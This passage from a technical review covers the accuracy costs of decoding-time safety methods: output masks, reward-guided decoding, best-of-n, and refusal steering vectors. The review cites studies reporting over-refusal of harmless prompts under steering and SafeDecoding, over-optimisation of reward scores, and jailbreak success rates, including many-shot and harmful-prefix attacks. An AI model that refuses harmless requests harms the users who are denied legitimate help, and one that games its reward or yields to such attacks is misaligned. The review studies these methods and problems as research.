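| Accuracy with a written request | 14.6% | 31.7% | 39.0% |
| Accuracy with the mask | 2.7% | 11.7% | 23.7% |
| Points lost | 11.9 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
| Share of baseline lost | 82% | 63% | 39% |

The loss in points rises and then falls with model size, but the smallest model had few points to lose. As a share of the baseline, the loss shrinks steadily. SmolLM2 1.7B, from another family, gained about 6 points of accuracy with the mask because it was bad at writing JSON on request. Ray's measure counts any gain as a loss of zero. Ray states that the study doesn't establish a scaling law, and three sizes of one family with a contrary result from another don't support one.

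Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task in which Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a JSON command. Every output was valid JSON, whether the prompt asked for that format or the mask enforced it, but 91.5% were correct with the prompt and only 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Calendar software would have accepted these commands and booked meetings of the wrong length.

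By the theorem, a mask that allowed the exact text the model was going to write could not have caused this drop. The mask may have ruled out the model's usual spacing or order of fields, which don't affect the meaning of JSON but do affect the tokens that follow. Or the software may have had a fault. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs applied the mask, so the software, rather than masking in general, may have caused some of the measured losses.

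On other tasks, the mask helps small models, and the benefit shrinks with size. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models on 14 tasks, such as extracting the details of a receipt. The table shows the average content score with and without one of the two masking programs tested.

| | Without a mask | With a mask | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
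| Qwen3 0.6B | 87.1% | 94.3% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.1% | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7% | 99.1% | 21.4 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 92.9% | 100% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The mask corrected errors such as writing a price as text instead of a number, but it couldn't make Qwen3 0.6B carry out both parts of an instruction to search the web and then send an email. The largest model gained nothing because it had no errors to correct. With 14 tasks, each task is worth 7.1 points, so the gains for Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 0.6B amount to about one task each. The two Llama models, which offer the cleanest comparison, gained the same amount.

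Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern at larger sizes. They asked Qwen3.5 models to join the last letters of four names, let them reason freely, and then used a mask that allowed only a four-letter answer. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points at 2 billion parameters, 5.5 at 4 billion, 5.2 at 9 billion and 1.8 at 27 billion. With eight names, the gains were 20.3, 3.8, 4.8 and 4.4 points. The smallest model's scores varied widely with the wording of the prompt, and the eight-name gains did not decline across the three larger models. Where gains do shrink, it is mainly because larger models leave fewer mistakes for the mask to correct.

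Estimates of how much time masking adds differ widely. In Chavan's tests, the faster masking program lowered generation speed by less than 4% for most models and the slower one by 9% to 13%. Galeone and colleagues found that masked requests took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as unmasked ones, but they used different software and did not separate slower generation from longer answers. The time needed to find the allowed tokens depends on the vocabulary and the rule, not on the model's parameters, so its share of the total running time should fall as models grow.

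### The headroom explanation

One account of these mixed results is that a format hurts a model only when the task already takes nearly all of its ability. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, calls the spare ability headroom. Writing valid JSON requires keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field order while solving the problem. A model with plenty of headroom can do both, while a model near its limit skips steps in the solution or makes more arithmetic errors.

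Fan tested the idea on 100 competition problems from the hardest level of a standard math dataset. The models either reasoned in free text or filled in a long JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer.

| | Free text | Long JSON form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% | −0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% | −36.2 |
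| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% | −28.0 |

On school mathematics, which was easy for all four models, the JSON form changed scores by no more than 4 points. When Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7%, so the longer instructions explain only 8 of the 36 points it lost.

If the account is right, a stronger model will lose accuracy once the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered 96.2% of 133 AIME competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It got 5 wrong in free text and 12 in JSON, a difference that could still be chance (p = 0.09). Its 4.0-point loss on graduate-level science could also be chance. On a much harder exam, where Opus solved under 30% of the problems in either format, the format made almost no difference. Fan expects this too, because a model that solves few problems in free text can't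 lose many correct answers in JSON.

The evidence that Sonnet had more headroom than Haiku calls for caution. The two models had almost the same accuracy in free text, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal headroom. Fan's other evidence is that Sonnet needed far less text, with a median of 94 tokens against Haiku's 665 on problems both solved. But when Fan later repeated one of the tests with the long form, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the fall to changes on the provider's servers. If the later scores are correct, Sonnet was never immune. Ceiling effects could also make strong models seem to have more headroom on easy tests, even if the format hampered every model equally.

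Fan didn't test token masking, and the explanation fits some safety constraints better than others. A rule that the model has to keep track of while it works might well use up spare ability, but spare ability can't make the correct word available if that word is banned.

The headroom account also implies that the loss should shrink with scale if people keep giving larger models the same tasks, but it may not if people move on to harder tasks as models improve.

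### Why Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in one study and none in another

Lee and colleagues found that formats slightly helped Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model that lost 36.2 points in Fan's test. Most of the difference comes from a limit on output length. Fan's main test stopped each answer at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's answers in the long JSON form reached that limit. Nearly all of these were wrong.

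| Haiku 4.5, hard mathematics | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, limit of 2,048 tokens | 88.7% | 0% |
| Long JSON form, 2,048 tokens | 52.5% | 49% |
| Long JSON form, 4,096 tokens | 81.7% | 9% |
| Long JSON form, 8,192 tokens | 84.0% | 2% |

With a limit of 8,192 tokens, which Lee and colleagues also used, the loss was only 4.7 points. Luv Verma found that Qwen3 8B solved 93.18% of a set of school mathematics problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 0.08% with 8. A constraint that makes answers longer can therefore seem to damage a model's reasoning when the model has only run out of tokens.

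The length of the form accounts for much of the rest. Lee and colleagues asked for just two fields, the reasoning and the answer. When Fan tried a similarly short form, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in free text in the same round of tests.

Differences in difficulty probably matter less. Fan used only the hardest level of problems, while Lee and colleagues' mathematics test was a general sample of competition problems. But Lee and colleagues also gave Haiku graduate-level science questions. It answered only 60.1% of them correctly in free text, and formats didn't lower that score either. A model working near its limit evidently need not lose accuracy if the form is short and there is enough space.

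The long form did interfere with GPT-4o-mini's ability to solve the problem. None of the model's answers reached the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens moved its score only from 34% to 36%, so running out of space can't explain the result.

### Reasoning first, formatting later

Letting the model finish reasoning before imposing a format recovers most of the loss. In Lee and colleagues' two-step version, the model first answers in free text, and a second request converts that answer to the required format. The average scores of the four Qwen3 and OLMo models then ranged from 1 point below their free-text scores to 8 points above, depending on the subject, so hardly any loss remained that could shrink with model size.

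Fan got similar results from a single prompt that told the model to think first and then fill in the form. Haiku recovered 80% of the accuracy it had lost, and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. Ray summarises the approach as "reason free, constrain late". In his small follow-up test, four models answered correctly 40.7% of the time with this approach, against 26.8% with the answer-only mask.

Part of the reason is that formats tend to shorten the reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free-text answer to the same question. Correct answers most often became wrong where the format had changed the length most, in either direction. An answer-only format removes all visible reasoning. Lee and colleagues cite a proof in CRANE that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve only problems solvable in a fixed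 number of parallel steps, however long the input.

The masking formula gives another reason. Once the model has written out a solution that ends in 42, it puts nearly all its probability on 42 when it reaches the answer field. The mask then removes little probability, so Z_t stays close to 1 and the program rarely has to choose among unlikely tokens. Reddy and colleagues built their method on this idea. The model first writes a draft without the mask, then a final version with it. The method helped at every size they tested, and the relative gain was largest in small models. A 1-billion-parameter model went from 10.2% to 20.9%.

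The two-step version roughly doubles the text the model generates. Switching on the mask partway through a single answer instead added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, thinking before the answer, as reasoning models do, removed most of the loss on reasoning tests but significantly lowered scores in 11 of 72 comparisons. On a writing test that required LaTeX, thinking first didn't close the gap, but the two-step version closed part of it.

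This remedy works less well for a ban on content. A model can work out that the gas is chloramine but still can't say so if the word is on the blocklist. In the Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues left gpt-oss-20b's reasoning unmasked, and the target words did not become consistently easier to guess from its descriptions. Unmasked reasoning can also contain the blocked words, so the operator has to hide it from users or check it separately.

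## Reward-guided decoding and repeated sampling

Softer forms of guided decoding use a safety score to favour some answers over others instead of banning words. How much they reduce performance depends mainly on how often the model would have given an acceptable answer anyway and how good the score is. As the main model grows, the extra computation for a small scoring model becomes negligible, but the few experiments that cover several model sizes don't show the loss of quality shrinking in the same way.

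### How a safety score changes the output

Suppose a reward model gives each complete answer y a score r(y), with higher scores for safer answers. The standard way to use the score is to reweight the model's probabilities:

p′(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p(y) is the original probability, a larger β makes the score count less, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores one point higher than another, a β of 0.5 multiplies its odds against the other by e², or about 7.4. As β approaches zero, all the probability shifts to the top-scoring answers.

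No program can list every possible answer, so practical methods approximate the formula. Some work token by token. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add a weighted reward to the model's own score for each of the most likely next tokens, usually ten. But a reward model may score an unfinished answer inaccurately, so Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a scorer to predict the reward that the finished answer will get.

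Other methods mix in the probabilities of a safer model. The mixed probability of a token is p + α(p_safe − p), where α is the strength. If the original model starts its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and the safer one 10% of the time, an α of 0.8 lowers that probability to 26%.

The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the model generates n complete answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This method was also used to repair watermarked answers.

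### Sampling until an answer passes

The added computation is easiest to see with a pass-or-fail check. Suppose a share q of the model's answers to a request is acceptable, and the system keeps sampling until one passes.

KL divergence measures how far this moves the output distribution:

KL = Σ p′(y) log(p′(y) / p(y))

It takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, and averages this over the answers the new system gives. It is zero when nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The cost then follows in three steps:

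1. Each try passes with probability q, so the average number of tries is 1/q.
2. Acceptable answers now share all the probability, so each one's probability rises from p(y) to p(y)/q.
3. The logarithm of that ratio is −log q for every answer the system can give, so the KL divergence is −log q.

| Share of acceptable answers, q | Average tries | KL divergence in nats | Answers needed in best-of-n |
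|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 917 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 2 |

The last column gives the n needed to keep unacceptable results to at most one in 10,000, if the score always ranks acceptable answers first. All n answers fail with probability (1 − q)^n. Best-of-n needs more computation than stopping at the first answer that passes, because it always generates all n answers.

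A large KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. If the check is perfect, acceptable answers keep their original proportions, as in the five-digit example when the program discards forbidden strings. The user then loses only time and computation.

A larger model therefore needs fewer tries only if it puts more probability on acceptable answers for the requests where they are rare. Suppose q, the probability that a try gives an acceptable answer, is 0.99 for 99% of requests and 0.01 for the rest. The model then needs 2.0 tries on average, and the hard requests account for half of them. Raising q to 0.999 on the easy requests lowers the average only to 1.99, while raising it to 0.1 on the hard ones lowers it to 1.1.

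An operator can cap the computation by refusing after, say, ten failed tries. If q is 0.01, about 90% of requests would then be refused. Refusal is a good outcome if the request was dangerous, but not if the checker was wrongly rejecting good answers.

### Do larger models give acceptable answers more often?

Model size makes almost no difference to ordinary toxicity. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) tested four pretrained LLaMA models on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 21.2% at 7 billion parameters, 20.4% at 13 billion, 21.0% at 33 billion and 21.5% at 65 billion.

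Results are mixed on whether larger models resist deliberate attacks better. Canale lists work in which models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Other work on the list found no relation between size and jailbreak resistance within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were easier to break with many-shot jailbreaks, in which the attacker fills the prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

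In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attacks succeeded more often against the larger of two small Qwen2.5 models. On the WildJailbreak prompts, the success rate on the first answer was 37.6% at 0.5 billion parameters and 67.3% at 1.5 billion. By the formula, the smaller model would need at least 1.6 tries on average to give a safe answer, and the larger at least 3.1. These are lower limits because a few very hard prompts can raise the average a lot. The smaller model may have looked safer partly because it was less able to carry out a harmful request.

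The condition for a shrinking cost can therefore hold for some risks but not others. It is least reliable under attack, because attackers look for requests where acceptable answers are rare.

### Best-of-n and over-optimisation

Best-of-n takes n times the computation for generation, plus n scorings, whatever the model's size. Many papers give its KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for 4 answers and 3.6 for 100. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the system draws.

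The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. A very certain model often repeats itself on short answers, so the reward model has fewer different answers to choose from, and best-of-n changes the output less than the formula predicts.

With an imperfect score, drawing more samples can eventually make the chosen answers worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers score 0 with a standard deviation of 2. If half the model's answers are correct, about one answer in six scores above 2, and half of those are wrong. Above any higher cutoff, most answers are wrong, so choosing the top-scoring answer from a large number of samples tends to select a wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this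 competition between high-scoring right and wrong answers and derives a warning sign from the scores alone.

In this example, a better model can use many more samples before the score becomes misleading. If 99% of its answers are correct, incorrect answers become as common as correct ones only among answers that score above 4.75, and about one answer in 5,700 scores that high.

The classic experiment didn't find such a delay in larger models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers with the imitators and scored them with the original. For best-of-n, the true score followed

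R = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the imitator. The true score peaks at d = a/2b and then falls. Larger imitators gave higher true scores.

Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of the model that writes the answers, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from selection. The true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between the proxy reward model's score and the true score was nearly the same. Over-optimisation in this test depended much more on the size of the reward model than on the size of the model it guided.

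Later studies of training found stronger effects of model size, but in different directions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models directly on human preferences between summaries. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost as soon as training moved it away from its starting point, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to this. These methods have no separate reward model, so the larger model may have done better because it also learned the preferences better. That would fit Gao and colleagues' result for larger reward models.

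In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models of different sizes to write stories, using a separate judge fixed at 4 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter reference model rated the stories. When the judge reasoned before each verdict, the 8-billion-parameter writer's ratings reached the highest peak but began to fall after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter writer's ratings peaked at about step 320, and those of the two smaller writers at about step 460, near the end of the run. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger writers achieved higher ratings.

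The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but they produced the lower-rated writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. An operator therefore can't choose a guide by its test accuracy alone. Neither study tested best-of-n, so they don't overturn Gao and colleagues' finding on it. That finding covers only two model sizes, though, which is little evidence for a general rule.

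More preference data also helps the reward score stay reliable when it is used to select outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the gain from optimisation is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the amount of preference data and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original model brings no more improvement without more data. The relationship held for best-of-n with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

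### Safety-guided decoding at several model sizes

Many papers on guided decoding report only higher reward. Khanov and colleagues, for example, raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA by 19.56%, but they measured it with the same reward model that guided the decoding. When the reward was weighted heavily, the answers became less relevant to the prompt and even the reward fell.

Deng and Raffel's experiment offers the best comparison across model sizes. They used one guide, based on GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters, on all four LLaMA models at the same strengths. At each step, they used the guide's scores to reweight the 20 most likely tokens. The toxicity figure is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

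| LLaMA model | 7 billion | 13 billion | 33 billion | 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity without the guide | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Toxicity at strength 100 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.229 | 0.232 |
| Perplexity without the guide | 12.93 | 11.81 | 10.80 | 10.42 |
| Perplexity at strength 100 | 15.13 | 13.79 | 12.79 | 12.27 |
| Rise in perplexity at strength 100 | 17% | 17% | 18% | 18% |
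| Rise in perplexity at strength 500 | 132% | 152% | 165% | 175% |
| Rise in perplexity at equal toxicity (0.221) | 17% | 18% | 23% | 25% |

At strength 100, the loss of fluency is about the same share of the baseline at every model size. In perplexity points, it falls slightly with size, from 2.2 to 1.9. But the same strength also removes a little less toxicity from the larger models, probably because a fixed reward, like a watermark's delta, changes fewer of a larger model's choices. The last row corrects for this by interpolating between strengths 100 and 200, and the corrected loss grows with size, to 2.6 points in the largest model.

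The trend is modest, and the measure is crude because GPT-2 XL is far weaker than the largest LLaMA, the continuations had at most 20 tokens, and fluent text can still be inaccurate. The unguided text also came from a slightly different sampling rule, which may explain part of the rise at every size. Meta trained the two larger models on more text, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

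A second experiment measures accuracy. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, guided two Llama 2 chat models with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model they had trained to recover after starting a harmful answer. TinyLlama drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. While the two models mostly agree, the program favours tokens that both rank highly. When they often disagree, which suggests an attack, it also admits TinyLlama's top choices and gives them more weight.

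The attack in the table supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. In each pair of figures, the first is for the model without the guide and the second is for the model with it.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 34.2% → 5.8% | 32.4% → 5.5% |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 4.15 → 4.08 | 4.40 → 4.36 |
| School mathematics score | 15.9 → 13.7 | 32.3 → 26.5 |
| Share of mathematics score lost | 14% | 18% |

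Both models end up about equally safe, so their losses can be compared fairly directly. The larger model loses slightly less helpfulness but more than twice as many points in mathematics. TinyLlama, the guide, is very poor at mathematics, so a better main model has more to lose by following it. A guide of fixed size and quality could therefore do more damage as the main model improves.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng also tested SafeDecoding, an earlier method whose guide is a safety-trained copy of the main model. It lowered mathematics scores by 1.3 points on the smaller model and 0.8 on the larger, which fits this explanation. But it barely reduced the success of the same attack, so the smaller loss came with much less protection. With SafeDecoding, the 7-billion-parameter model also wrongly refused 28.4% of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with 20.0% without a defence and 20.8% with TinyLlama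 as the guide.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* tests repeated sampling for safety at two model sizes, which is rare. Its method selects among several answers by comparing the model's activations with those of its base model. With a fixed choice of layer, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell by about 13 points in both Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 1.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.4 at 1.5 billion. Both models started at about 31%, too close to guessing for the test to show much of a loss.

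None of these experiments isolates the effect of size on usefulness at equal safety across a wide range of models.

### The computation needed for a guide

The trend is much clearer for the compute needed to run a small guide. Deng and Raffel's guide needs about 3.4 billion arithmetic operations to score 20 candidates for one token, whatever model it guides, so its share of the total compute shrinks as the guided model grows.

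| Guided model | Operations per token without the guide | Added by the guide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.4 billion | 240% |
| LLaMA 7B | 12.9 billion | 26% |
| LLaMA 13B | 25.2 billion | 14% |
| LLaMA 33B | 63.8 billion | 5% |
| LLaMA 65B | 128.9 billion | 3% |

The relative overhead of best-of-n does not shrink as the base model grows. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) estimates that generating ten answers instead of one adds nine times the base computation for both GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B, while a larger guide adds 4.3 times the base computation for GPT-2 Large but only 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B.

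Better designs reduce the overhead further. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) describes a guide that scores all possible next tokens at once instead of one by one. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) rejects bad segments before the model finishes the answer, which cuts decoding time by about 70% compared with earlier guided methods. Mudgal and colleagues choose among short blocks of text and match the reward of ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples.

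A guide can even speed up generation. Because TinyLlama also drafts text for the main model, Wang, Zhu and Cheng's system took 11% less time per token than the unguided 7-billion-parameter model and 29% less than the 13-billion-parameter one. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) used small-model drafts in a soft version of best-of-n and cut latency by up to 28%, though they tested reasoning tasks rather than safety.

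These savings depend on the guide staying small. Raychev and colleagues got better results from judges larger than the model they were training, and the mathematics losses under TinyLlama show that a weak guide can make a stronger model perform worse. If operators enlarge the guide along with the main model, its share of the computation stops falling. A guide one tenth the size of the main model that scores 20 candidates separately at each step would triple the total computation at any scale.

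## Refusal steering: side effects on general ability

Refusal steering can make a model refuse dangerous requests more often, but it can also lower its scores in mathematics and general knowledge. The same steering recipe seems to change larger models less, so a large model may keep its scores because the steering barely affects it. The few experiments that account for this show no clear decline in side effects as models get larger.

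### Building and adding a steering vector

In Llama 2 7B, each layer represents a token as a list of 4,096 activations. The steering vector has the same length, and adding it gives:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the original list, v is the vector, and a is the strength. A negative a pushes the model the opposite way.

The usual recipe for v is contrastive activation addition. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied it to dangerous requests that each came with two possible answers. One request asks for help stealing money, and the model can choose between declining and offering tips. The recipe has four steps:

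1. Run the model on the request with the refusing answer, and record the activations of the last token at a chosen layer.
2. Do the same with the complying answer.
3. Subtract the second list from the first.
4. Average the differences over all the requests.

Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each request, such as its topic, and keeps what the refusing answers have in common.

The best layer to steer is usually somewhere in the middle of the network, but it varies between models. Ali and colleagues found the largest effects about 40% of the way through Llama 2. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, selected layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

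The same value of a can also change activations slightly in one model and greatly in another, because the typical activation length differs between models. Raj therefore reports the added vector's length as a share of the typical activation length. A vector of length 10 is a 20% change to activations of length 50, but a 5% change to activations of length 200.

### Why strong steering damages answers

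Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate two effects of steering. Preference is how strongly the model favours an answer with the desired trait over one without it, and utility is how likely the model is to give a coherent, relevant answer. In their account, training concentrates a model's activations in a limited region, and the later layers learn to work with activations from that region. Weak steering keeps activations close to the region, but strong steering produces activations unlike those the later layers learned to handle, and the text deteriorates.

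They describe the deterioration with a validity factor:

D(a) = (1 + (a − a₀)² / L)^(−p)

The factor is 1 at the strength a₀, where the steered activations meet the familiar region, and falls towards 0 as they move away. L and p set how quickly it falls. Utility depends on D(a) alone, while the gain in preference is roughly proportional to a × D(a). With a₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, the formula gives:

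| Strength a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity D(a) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gain in preference, a × D(a) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Doubling the steering strength from 1 to 2 increases the gain by a quarter but cuts validity from 0.8 to 0.5. Doubling it again to 4 eliminates that increase and most of the remaining validity.

Curves of this shape closely fit Xu and colleagues' measurements on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. This only modestly supports the geometric explanation, because a curve with several adjustable constants can fit many smooth declines. The two models are also too similar in size to show whether L, the tolerance for strong steering, grows with scale.

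An experiment on refusal shows how steep the decline can be. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. This one had 24,576 features, with 32 active per token. They identified the features active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, chose the one that most reliably increased refusals, and held it at a high value throughout each answer.

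| Phi-3 Mini | Unsteered | Safety instruction in the prompt | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the feature from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by 5 points and lowered the MMLU score by 23 points. The model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions, so it must have answered more of them incorrectly. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that refusal may be more entangled with general ability than researchers had assumed.

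The written safety instruction left both test scores almost unchanged. It stopped fewer single harmful prompts than steering did, but it worked better against attacks that build up over several turns. These attacks succeeded 29% of the time with the instruction, 33% with the feature set to 12, and 56% with no defence.

### Larger models respond less to the same recipe

Ali and colleagues applied the refusal recipe to the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used the same examples for all three but extracted a separate vector from each model. They then tried every layer and recorded how much steering changed the probability of the refusing answer on held-out multiple-choice questions. They summarise the peak effect as

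y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest.

This is weak evidence for a scaling law. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three declining points, so the fit doesn't test the formula. Nearly all the decline also occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters, with almost none in the much larger step from 13 to 70 billion.

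Ali and colleagues suspect that the vector has less effect in a larger model because the model does more computation after the steered layer. The models may also have had little room to move further towards refusal, since safety training had already pushed them that way. At every size, steering away from refusal had more effect than steering towards it. The vector may also have been smaller relative to the activations in the larger models. The earlier truthfulness experiment on Pythia models has the same ambiguity.

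The study didn't measure general ability, but its result affects how to read studies that did. If the effect is proportional to steering strength, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about two and a half times the strength to show the same change as the 7-billion-parameter model. On the invented curve above, raising the strength from 1 to 2.5 lowers validity from 0.8 to 0.39. The larger model might still lose no more than the small one, even with stronger steering. Only ability tests at equal refusal rates could show whether it does.

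### Comparing models at the same effect

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It steered Gemma 2 models towards expressing chosen concepts. One method raised the concept score by 1.20 points at 2 billion parameters and 1.30 at 9 billion. The average of eleven side effects, rescaled to make them comparable, was 0.11 for the smaller model and 0.12 for the larger. That is about 0.09 per point of effect in both, so the larger model had no advantage. The comparison covers only two sizes and doesn't involve refusal, and an average of eleven measures can hide opposite changes in individual ones. No steering method at either size beat a plain written instruction on both effect and side effects.

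Raj instead set a cap on the loss of ability and looked for the largest change in behaviour within it. The study covered seven behaviours, including refusal, in four models. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer with the largest effect, then tried steering strengths from −2 to 2. A strength was acceptable only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss larger than the cap on each of three tests (MMLU, a science test and a commonsense test). Raj then tested the best acceptable setting, unchanged, on new questions.

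Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases. In some of them, no steering at all was the best acceptable choice.

| Cap on lost accuracy | Cases with a usable setting | Settings that passed the second check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point cap, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but most of them failed the ability tests. Some of these failures may be noise, since a test with about 1,500 questions can rarely rule out a one-point loss.

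The cap also protects only the abilities it covers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points under the 3-point settings. The test had only 64 questions, and the decline was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average drop is still a reason for caution. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. It found that such side effects were widespread but largely predictable. These predictions could help an operator decide what to test.

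Steering towards refusal did not raise the average refusal score when the models in Raj's study wrote full answers. Raj had chosen the settings on multiple-choice questions. Another language model scored the written answers for refusal from 0 to 4, and the average was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with it. A vector that makes a model choose the refusing option more often may therefore not make it refuse more often in conversation. This is also a reason for caution about Ali and colleagues' trend, which rests entirely on multiple-choice questions.

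Raj's procedure would suit a study of scale, which could compare the largest gain in refusals under a 3-point cap at each model size. But all four models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Side effects in models with up to 70 billion parameters

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested MMLU on a wider range of sizes. They steered towards and away from three behaviours (a preference for short-term rewards, opposition to LGBTQ rights, and self-awareness) at a strength of 1.5. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family:

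| MMLU accuracy | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 66.6% | 46.1% | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| Lowest of six steered scores | 66.5% | 42.9% | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| Highest of six steered scores | 67.1% | 58.4% | 78.4% | 81.4% |

Most of the changes are small, and they don't shrink steadily with model size. The 3-billion-parameter model lost almost nothing, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models each lost about 1.4 points on average. Llama 2 7B, from another model family, had the largest loss in the study, falling from 59.6% to 51.1%.

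The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained up to 12.3 points, but its unsteered score is suspiciously low, 20 points below the 3-billion-parameter model's. It may have given answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read, and steering may have sometimes corrected the format. On TriviaQA, every Qwen model scored exactly the same with and without steering, so the vectors may have barely affected those answers. Li and colleagues used the same steering strength for every model, and none of their vectors was for refusal.

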